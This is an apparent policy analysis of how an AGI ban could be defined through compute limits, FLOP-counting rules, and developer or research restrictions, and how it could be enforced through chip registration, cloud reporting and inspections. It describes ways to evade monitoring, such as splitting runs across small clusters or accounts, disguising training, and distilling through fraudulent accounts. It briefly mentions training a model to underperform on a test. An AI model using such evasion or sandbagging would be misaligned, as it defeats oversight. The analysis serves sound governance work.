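A compute limit could miss most distilled models, scaffolds and combinations of narrow systems, even if governments lowered it every year as training got cheaper, because none of these needs a large new training run. A ban could instead cover certain models, complete systems, developers or kinds of research, or it could prohibit AGI. If it uses a compute limit, it also needs rules for which computation to count, and the total for one small student model can differ by a factor of 5,000 depending on those rules.

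| What the ban covers | What it would stop | What it would miss | Lawful work it would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI itself | Every route, on paper | Anything people recognise too late | Little, if the definition is clear |
| Large training runs | Bigger frontier models | Cheap distillation, scaffolds, combined narrow systems | Large narrow models, such as weather forecasters |
| Models above a test score | Strong students too | Scaffolds and combined systems | Use of many existing models |
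| Whole systems | Scaffolds and combined systems | Systems without a clear owner | Ordinary software that calls an AI model |
| Large developers | Every route, inside those companies | Every route, everywhere else | Those companies' other AI work |
| Research | New methods for any route | Methods already published | University research, product development |

### Banning AGI itself

The most direct law would forbid anyone to build AGI by any means. Miotti's treaty has such a clause, and Article I of the MIRI draft does the same for superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define by its ability to destroy humanity. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer objects that a law that identifies the forbidden thing by the extinction it causes can't be applied in time to prevent that extinction. The lawyer would instead prohibit the steps that lead there, as nuclear agreements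 do. Nuclear inspectors work with "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so they can act before anyone has a bomb.

The objection is weaker against a ban on AGI, because people could test what a system can do before it harmed anyone. But the system would already exist by then, and its developer might have copied or released it. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, whereas the FLOP needed for a given ability falls every year and depends on the route taken to reach it.

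In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt (2024) doubts that a vague definition would make a ban unworkable. Courts decide murder cases even though murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe directly. tsvibt suggests making it illegal to write AGI, to conspire to write it, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making it. Such a law would discourage people even if they could easily evade it, since most researchers want to publish their work and have society's approval. It would also cover any route by which someone was trying to build AGI. But it would miss a patchwork of systems that added up to AGI without anyone planning it, and companies could remove the word "AGI" from their job descriptions.

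The lawyer replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but not an AGI ban that companies mostly get around. Multinationals keep their tax arrangements just inside the law while defeating its purpose, and AI companies could do the same, especially if the penalty is only a fine. The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices already has this weakness, because it bans selling or using certain systems but not building them internally.

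A reader in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample. It keeps some of its rules vague and penalises companies that obey the letter of the law in bad faith, but it also publishes answers to questions from company lawyers. This works because companies trust the officials to use their discretion well. For it to work in an international ban, the United States and China would both have to trust one group of officials to do the same.

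In their draft, Scher and colleagues try to connect a precise limit to the vaguer purpose by presuming that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption removes the need to prove intent only after someone has broken a limit, so it doesn't cover distillation or scaffolds that stay within the limits.

### Training runs, models and systems

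A limit on training runs lets regulators act early and affects little other work except large narrow models, which the MIRI draft can exempt.

A rule about finished models could catch a strong student model that took little computation to train. One reader of the lawyer's post described a proposal to ban the training of any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or is likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The score limit would apply however little computation the training took. But GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, so the limit would now rule out many ordinary models. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the exam. The rule would also require someone to predict the score before training, which nobody can do reliably.

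A rule about models also misses what people build around them. Caputo points out that the EU AI Act covers general-purpose "models", a word that was reasonable when legislators drafted the Act but fits badly now that systems and agents are becoming important sources of risk.

Aguirre's cap avoids this problem by applying to a system's output. When a system consults several models, the total includes the compute used to train all of them. But this makes it hard to set a low limit. If legislators applied MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP to outputs, every answer from DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal, since training R1 took about four times that. A strict rule about systems would therefore ban the use of many existing models. It would also affect a hotel that connects a chatbot to its booking software, because the hotel would have made a new system. The hotel would have to check that system again whenever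 it added a tool.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers, not particular models. To show how regulating particular models can fail, they cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024 but was almost certainly too small to come under the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a California bill of that year. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

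Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might have a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it, and using them together would be dangerous. Or it might fail to protect a new training method from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and depend on how the whole firm behaves, rather than to drug makers, whose products authorities can approve one at a time.

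Their sample law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Such a threshold is easy to check and spares small companies. It would also need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

The proposal is a way to decide who must follow safety rules. As the basis for a ban, it would let a government restrict distillation, scaffolds, teams of agents and automated research inside the largest companies, where most new methods for frontier AI probably originate. But it would miss anyone who spends less than the threshold. DeepSeek's 800,000 training samples cost about $10,000 to generate, a hundred-thousandth of that amount. A ban would need another rule for small developers who start from open weights.

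American states have already moved partly in this direction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York now defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute. The old definition covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The new one, like California's, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

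### How to add up the computation

A legal definition must specify what counts as one FLOP, because chips can do more operations in the same time when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the length of the numbers, 10^24 operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10^24. The same number of operations on 8-bit numbers still counts as 10^24, so a developer can't lower the count by using numbers shorter than 16 bits.

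It is harder to decide which operations belong to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions. Should a developer count the computation that produced synthetic training data? If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training? If a large model discovers a much more efficient design, should the large model's total count toward a small model built to that design? Legislators can answer these questions, but different states may answer them differently, and developers will look for the most convenient answer.

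Aguirre's answer is the broadest. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, he defines a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed a given output. The graph for a chatbot's answer includes the computation that produced the answer, the training and fine-tuning of the model, and the preparation of its data. If another model wrote some of the data, the graph includes that model's training too, and so on back through earlier models. It stops only where a person has made a significant change to the material. A distilled model's total compute therefore includes the compute used to train its teacher.

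*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles that are easier to apply. A developer would count all the computation and money it spends on a project, including data generation, teacher models and abandoned attempts. It could leave out free, open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Regulators would accept reasonable estimates but require itemised reports that they can audit. Cost and computation would have separate thresholds, because a developer can avoid computation by spending more money on human-written data instead of generating data with a model. Regulators would also update the thresholds and standards regularly.

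Casper and colleagues particularly want to close what they call the distillation loophole. For example, the widely quoted $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training a reasoning model from the R1 project, whose output DeepSeek used to improve V3. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, would allow that omission.

Aguirre counts abandoned runs differently from Casper and colleagues. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best. Casper and colleagues would count all ten runs, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over MIRI's limit. Aguirre would count only the successful run if a person chose it. If a program chose it, all ten would presumably count, since each result could have affected the choice. Under Aguirre's rule, developers could therefore leave the other nine runs out of the total by having an employee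 confirm the program's choice.

### One student under several rules

The 32-billion-parameter student model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output is a good test case for a legal definition of the ban. That training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | What it counts | Total FLOP | Over a 10^24 limit? |
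|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The new run | 1.5 × 10^21 | No |
| Casper and colleagues, outside developer | The new run and running the teacher | About 2 × 10^21 | No |
| California's method | The base model and the new run | 3.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues, DeepSeek | The teacher and the new run | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Aguirre's causal graph | Everything | At least 7.5 × 10^24 | Yes |

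The MIRI draft treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, with its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Training the student uses far less than that and would not need approval. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but it defines a training run as only computation that changes a model's parameters, so running the teacher does not count toward the total.

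Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, what counts depends on who trains the student. DeepSeek would have to count the computation used to train R1, the teacher, because it made R1 itself. Another company could download R1 and Qwen2.5 for free and leave out the computation used to train them, though it would count the computation it used to run R1. The difference makes sense in a rule about how much a developer has invested, but the two students would be equally capable. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything a developer itself released within about the previous six months, so that developers can't publish a half-finished model and then exempt it.

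The laws in force show how legislators have dealt with the same questions, though none sets out to ban anything. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The student's total therefore includes the base model's, but SB 53 doesn't mention a teacher.

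The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, include pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 2025 also counted teacher models, which Casper and colleagues note with approval. The guidelines it published that July suggest, as a rule of thumb, that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For Qwen2.5-32B, a third is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 800 times what the student took.

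New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went furthest, covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. JD Supra describes distillation under the clause as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Cooley reports that the amended act no longer contains the clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the distillation clause was removed before it could apply to anyone.

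The clause would not have covered the R1 student anyway. R1 took about 4% of the computation that the act requires for a frontier model, and the student cost far less than $5 million. On MIRI's figures, $5 million pays for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a student trained at the draft's ceiling would also have cost too little to be covered. None of the totals in the table reaches the European or Californian threshold. Counting a model's ancestors makes a difference only if the limit is low, as it would be in a ban.

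### What ancestry rules would do to users of open models

A ban that set a low compute limit and counted all the training compute of a model's ancestors would turn many people who pose no obvious danger into lawbreakers. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B on 10 million tokens of its own notes so that the model uses the right abbreviations. By the 6ND formula, this takes about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, or around 80 minutes on one H100. The adapted model would inherit 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP from its base and be illegal under a 10^24 limit. If a student used R1 to label emails and then trained a tiny spam filter on the labels, the filter would inherit 4 × 10^24 FLOP under Aguirre's definition.

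Governments could exempt very small training runs from the ancestry count. A minimum of 10^20 FLOP would exempt the clinic and still cover the R1 student. But no minimum based on computation alone separates harmless fine-tuning from useful distillation. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 reasoning samples from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which even at the chips' full speed is about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, below the 10^20 minimum. The resulting model, s1, solved over half of the AIME 2024 problems.

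Any recent collection of web text probably contains answers from OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek's did. On a strict reading of Aguirre's definition, the total computation for a model trained on that text includes the computation that went into OpenAI's models, which is more than 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 alone. Almost every new language model would then exceed MIRI's limit, including small ones that a ban is meant to allow.

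Aguirre's graph stops where a person has made a significant change, which creates a loophole. If five minutes of editing per sample counted as significant, people could rework all 800,000 of DeepSeek's samples in about 67,000 hours. At $15 an hour this would cost about $1 million, and the teacher model's compute would no longer count toward the student's total.

Exempting open resources, as Casper and colleagues propose, would protect the clinic and cover much of the web text. Their main reason is that an open model's abilities are already available to anyone. This is reasonable under a ban if the student only copies the open model. It is less convincing if a developer combines several open teachers or trains repeatedly on verified answers, since those methods can produce a model more capable than the open ones.

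A narrower rule could count a teacher model only when its weights are closed. That would cover someone who distils Astra through its ordinary interface, which spreads abilities that OpenAI still controls, but not someone who adapts a downloaded model. It would still cover small users who train on a chatbot's answers, so the government would need to exempt some of them based on their purpose. The government would also have to prove where the training data came from.

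Counting rules also have to cover training that is divided among developers. Forty developers could each train an expert from the same open model and merge the results. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as one developer, so an organised project would have to add its runs together. People who only publish experts for others to use would not have to, and neither would someone who later downloaded and merged them. Aguirre's causal graph would include every run, counting the shared starting model once.

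### MIRI's restrictions on research

Because a cap on training misses so much, the draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. An international body could classify restricted research as controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

The wording is least clear about scaffolds. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and other methods that don't change parameters. Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. Its examples of restricted AI methods concern training: making general-purpose models much more capable, greatly reducing the computation they need, training them outside monitored facilities, or evading the compute limits. But according to the notes on the article, the prohibition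 would also need to cover better inference algorithms.

Suppose a researcher invents a way for a fixed model to search through its own possible answers, and the model becomes much better at long tasks. The method changes no parameters and isn't among the article's examples. The drafting notes would still restrict it, as would the article's general wording if the improvement were large enough. Courts and governments normally start with a treaty's text and purpose and treat drafting notes as secondary. Here the purpose supports a broad reading but the examples support a narrow one, so a final version would have to settle the question in the article itself.

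If the restriction does cover inference, research will be hard to distinguish from ordinary product development. Summarising a long conversation, which looks like a convenience for users, nearly tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3 when combined with retaining the model's reasoning. Software companies make changes like this all the time, so requiring permission for each would affect far more people than the specialists who would be monitored under the draft. Leaving them all unrestricted would let developers keep improving scaffolds for as long as they had ideas.

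The body in charge of research controls could revise the categories as it learned more, subject to a veto by the United States or China. That flexibility is useful, but a project that was lawful when it began could later become illegal. The restrictions also come too late for published methods. Prohibiting research on better distillation wouldn't stop anyone from following the recipe in the R1 paper, because following a recipe isn't research and the training is small enough to be legal.

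### Testing whether a system is narrow

The MIRI draft exempts research on specific applications if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Some of its examples, such as climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, are fairly clear, but "scientific discovery" is not, because an AI that could do science in general would need most human intellectual skills. tsvibt warns about developers describing such a general AI scientist as a mere tool that thinks but doesn't act.

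It is also hard to predict where a method will prove useful. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation between languages, which would ordinarily count as a specific application. An official reading the paper in advance might well have exempted the design behind today's language models.

Aguirre offers a more definite test for systems, based on three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it performs tasks that its developers didn't specifically train it for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. He rates a self-driving car as autonomous but not general,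 the protein predictor AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, and GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent in this sense.

Keep the Future Human bases its requirements on how many of these properties are strong in a system. Training a system with only one requires no permission. The developer of a system with two must register, and the developer of a system with all three must have a safety plan approved in advance. The proposal prohibits outright only systems above the compute limits, so a ban on AGI would have to extend the prohibition to any system with all three properties.

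The test works badly if regulators apply it to one component at a time. A general but mediocre language model, a set of expert narrow systems and a program that carries out long tasks could each be strong in only one of the three properties. A system that combined them could be strong in all three if it had enough narrow systems to cover a broad range of work. Regulators would have to test the combined system, and test it again whenever somebody added a component.

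A legal definition would also have to make clear whether its test applies to a finished system or to a method of making one. Aguirre counts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as general. Its learning method looks general because it can master Go, chess and many video games, but each trained copy looks narrow because it plays only the game it learned.

A simple test would be to try a trained system on tasks outside its declared field. This could miss abilities that a small change would bring out, and Aguirre's definitions rightly take easy modifications into account. Regulators could therefore fine-tune the system briefly on unrelated tasks and compare it with an untrained model given the same fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract-review model scores 27% on a four-option physics exam, which is about chance. After a day of fine-tuning it scores 60%, while the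 untrained model still scores 26%. The contract model evidently had considerable general ability that the first test didn't show.

Many useful specialist models would fail this standard, because a model that understands contracts needs a broad command of language. A ban could allow such models up to some level of general ability, but then it would need a capability threshold, which its drafters hoped to avoid by counting FLOP. A specialist that passed would also tell us little about a patchwork that includes it, because even a completely narrow protein predictor can make an orchestrator more capable.

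In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken every precaution. The burden of proof would be on developers, who could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. Courts could also order developers to stop activities that endangered the public.

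The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. If one company's rented language model and another company's trading agent together caused a loss, each company could be liable for all of it and would have a reason to find out what customers were connecting to its product. The threat of damages would deter people who couldn't pay them much less, and no payment could make up for the kind of catastrophe a ban is supposed to prevent.

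## Detecting violations and enforcing the ban

The chance of catching a violation depends mostly on how much hardware it needs and for how long. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply, while a new scaffold can be a text file on a laptop. The other routes fall somewhere between these two.

### Registering the chips

Scher and colleagues propose that governments register every "covered chip cluster", defined in the original draft as any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on one job over any network. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and list the location, type and quantity of the chips. They would update the list every 90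 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, though someone with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

The number 16 comes from a calculation about time. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and training might keep it half busy:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

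At that rate, an unregistered cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring would begin, in 7.3 days, but takes two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP.

The same arithmetic gives the hardware that a developer would need to finish a prohibited run in 100 days.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 120 | Probably difficult |
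| 10^25 FLOP | About 1,200 | Unclear |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 12,000 | Fairly easy |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 120,000 | Easy |

The last column is based on the judgement of Scher and colleagues, who think intelligence services can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips but would have trouble finding sites with fewer than 100. Large sites are easier to detect partly because of their power use. Scher (2025) says an H100 draws about as much power as an average home in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft. Detection is therefore most reliable for runs that could beat today's frontier models and least reliable for runs slightly above the limit.

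A government would have to use sales records, compulsory reporting and ordinary police work to find smaller sites. Other governments would have to believe that it had looked, so the draft also lets them demand inspections of suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher guesses that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, although China is building its own supply chain.

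### Networks of small clusters

A developer could try to avoid registration by spreading a run over many small clusters. The original definition already made such a network illegal. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges, inspectors who found one small cluster would have had trouble showing that it belonged to a larger network.

MIRI had relied on the network being too slow for training. It chose 25 gigabits a second because that is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the links developers normally use for training. But researchers have been learning to train with less communication. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites experiments that matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. Those experiments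 used only four servers with eight H100s each, and the models had at most a billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the approach works for frontier models.

In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit that also requires a cluster to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Each small cluster in such a network typically has to hold a copy of the model it is training, so limiting memory restricts the model's size. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

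The number of sites might stop a determined government, even though doubling the cost wouldn't. MIRI expects such a run to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who could report it. These estimates are for frontier-scale training and come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller published experiments. A smaller run of 10^25 FLOP, still ten times the limit, would need only about 75 clusters of 16 H100s for 100 days if the network caused no delays, and far fewer people would know about it.

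### Jobs divided among cloud providers

Many developers rent chips, and a customer could divide a large job among several accounts or companies. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. The parts might run one after another or at the same time. A customer might also disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

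Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which could link the parts of a training run split between companies. The companies already record which hardware a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out, so they would not have to read the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and could start soon, and that the main difficulty is getting countries to share the reports.

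Two of their assumptions fit a low cap badly. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the training, which is reasonable for a run that costs $100 million. A run at the MIRI ceiling cost about $1 million in 2025, and far more companies could host that. They also count a developer as effectively stopped if avoiding detection makes its training take three years or more, because the frontier will have advanced by then. Under a ban the frontier would not advance, so a model trained secretly for three years could still be the best in the world.

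### Telling training from inference

A registered data centre would be free to run existing models, so inspectors would need to tell that apart from training a new one. Network traffic is probably the best clue. In large-scale training, groups of chips work on different batches of text and repeatedly exchange the resulting changes to the weights. For a model with 91 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, one exchange is 182 gigabytes, which takes nearly a minute at 25 gigabits a second. By contrast, sixteen H100s running the same model would generate at most about 87,000 tokens a second, or roughly a third of a megabyte of text.

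Inspectors could put slow links between groups of chips, which would hardly affect inference but would make a large training run spend most of its time waiting for data. This would stop working if people learned to train well over slow connections. Inspectors could also require the owner to declare what the chips computed, then rerun a sample of it on other machines to check. Scher calls this research early-stage and says "we're not totally sure what to do".

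Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference because the model's attempts at a problem are inference. When a developer trains a model only on its own verified solutions, generating the attempts can take about 11 times as much computation as the training. The chips that generate them send out text and occasionally receive new weights. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes and can be sent in about 20 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, so slow links would barely hinder the process.

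Repeating a sample of the work would confirm that the chips had run a model on mathematics problems, as the owner declared, but it would not show whether anybody later trained on the solutions. To learn that, inspectors would have to track the solutions after they left the data center, which would mean looking much more closely at the customer's business.

### The response to distillation in 2026

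Distilling a closed model through its ordinary interface leaves records with the company that runs it. In 2026, American companies and agencies published a good deal about what they had found in such records. They were concerned about Chinese competition, but a ban would depend on the same kind of detection.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A second report, released on 10 September, names seven Chinese laboratories and gives much larger numbers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

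| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

Two days earlier, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, had issued a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies advised AI companies to watch for unusual use, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that models trained on those answers turn out worse. Altered answers might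 also reach innocent customers, such as researchers who send a model thousands of similar questions to test it.

The accusations are probably right in outline, but outsiders can't check the numbers, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' warning lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, yet R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so that part must refer to later versions or be mistaken. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime replies that distillation is standard practice in the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder".

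Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. That is quicker than most investigations. But if the reported numbers are right, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, while DeepSeek used only about 800,000 samples to train student models from R1. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) puts the peak of the Alibaba traffic at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, somebody could collect 800,000 samples in under seven hours.

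Detecting a campaign doesn't necessarily end it, either. Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters reported in late June, and Anthropic's September figures run through July. If both concern the same campaign, the exchanges continued for weeks after Anthropic knew about them. Closing the accounts stops further copying, but the company keeps the text it has already copied.

Better protection seems to help. Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but switched to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were too strong. The American agencies, however, say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The defences may therefore protect some abilities much better than others.

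### Post-training and scaffolds

A developer who post-trains an open model on its own chips leaves no records with any provider. The training can finish within a day or two on a cluster small enough to escape registration. An inspector would have to arrive during the run, know what the cluster was doing, and show that it broke a rule. The MIRI draft wouldn't prohibit this training. If a stricter law did, the authorities would most likely learn about a violation when somebody published the model or started selling access to it.

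Scaffold design is even harder to detect. People write scaffolds with the same tools they use for other software, and testing a small one looks like ordinary use of a model. Heavy use is easier to detect, but it doesn't show whether the scaffold works well. A company might use a billion tokens because it has found a way to automate research, or because its agents keep rereading their own notes.

Combining narrow systems produces traffic between services. Each company running a service could see its own part of that traffic, but none would necessarily see all of it. A company that runs a translation service can see that a customer sends it a lot of contracts, but not that the customer's orchestrator also runs a laboratory and trades shares.

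### Limits on inference and access

Restricting inference would affect several of these routes at once, because people have to run a model to distil it, to use it in a scaffold, or to let it do research. *Keep the Future Human* suggests building the restriction into the chips. A chip could stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed its permission, or it could connect only to other chips on an approved list. The regulator could shut down a dangerous model by not renewing permission for the chips that run it.

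Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less confident, since a chip's owner might be a government with years to break into it. They cite an estimate that adequate protection against such an owner would take two to five years to develop, after which somebody would have to make new chips or alter the old ones. Until then, they would rely on on-site inspectors.

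A limit on quantity would also miss small users, because 16 unregistered H100s are enough to use 10,000 times the normal number of tokens on a task in a day or two. To stop that, regulators would have to lower the registration threshold a long way or monitor what people use models for. AI companies already look for customers who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues aren't sure how complete that monitoring is. Requests to improve a training method are also much harder to identify than requests for a pathogen, because they resemble normal engineering.

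Access rules are easier to introduce. A company can check customers' identities, cap how much each may use, hide the model's reasoning, or offer its strongest model only to organisations it knows. These measures would considerably slow distillation of closed models, and Anthropic already uses some of them. They don't restrict models with open weights. They also leave companies free to use their own best models to train other models and do research, so a ban would also need inspectors inside those companies.

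### Researchers, whistleblowers and publication

When an activity leaves no trace in hardware, the authorities have to learn about it from people. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum. The draft cites a precedent from 1994, when an international centre began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

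The leading AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Interviewing that many people is feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The smaller figures are relevant to how many people could invent a better way to pretrain a frontier model, but the number who could follow a published distillation recipe or improve a scaffold is much closer to the larger figures.

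Whistleblowers work best against large projects. A secret network with tens of thousands of sites could hardly keep every technician quiet, but a group of three friends with a rented server might include no one who wants to report it. Scher himself calls checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

The draft has one useful indirect check for forbidden research. Developers would have to submit their code before any monitored run. A new method in the code, or a model that turned out much better than its computation should allow, would suggest that somebody had been doing such research. This would catch people who want to use their discovery in a monitored run, but not those who keep it for smaller runs.

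Limits on publication would slow the spread of new methods even if they didn't prevent their invention, but they couldn't withdraw the recipes, scaffolds and weights that are already public.

### Surveillance, free expression and lost benefits

A system that inventories chips, watches data centres and tracks researchers would give governments a lot of power. *Keep the Future Human* replies that a cap on computation can be unobtrusive, because only a handful of large companies make and host the relevant hardware. Their chips could report how much they compute without revealing the data or the model, and anyone could inspect the reporting software. That is a fair answer for very large clusters, but it doesn't apply to rules about what people may ask a model to do.

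The number of people under surveillance would also grow. Aguirre accepts that as chips get faster, a fixed limit would cover ever smaller clusters, possibly down to a single processor. More efficient training has a similar effect. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the registration threshold falls with it, the threshold drops from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues don't want anyone to monitor home computers, and give this as a reason for restricting research.

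They concede that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised chips and lists of scientists. They reply that the alternative is worse, because without a ban a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. They propose shared international control, narrow powers and openness to restrain the authorities enforcing the ban. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near will find this unconvincing, because the ban would bring a certain and immediate loss of privacy to prevent a danger that is neither certain nor immediate.

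In the United States, restricting the spread of information may violate the First Amendment. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to classified documents. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a rule is constitutional. The government also restricted cryptography as a munition until 1996, but strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

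Scher and colleagues hope to keep the research restrictions narrow enough to have little effect outside AI. They also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain recombinant DNA experiments. Their case is more persuasive for research on training methods, which specialists do with specialised equipment, than for research on scaffolds. A law against publishing something like PRO-LONG's short instructions to a model would come close to forbidding advice on how to use a legal product.

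The remaining objection is that a ban gives up the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues answer that people would keep today's models and could go on developing narrow ones, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But the more a government restricts inference and access to close the other routes, the less people would get out of today's models, which weakens the first point.

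### The US–China talks

Enforcement on this scale could work only if the United States and China let each other's inspectors in. At the end of September 2026, their presidents agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

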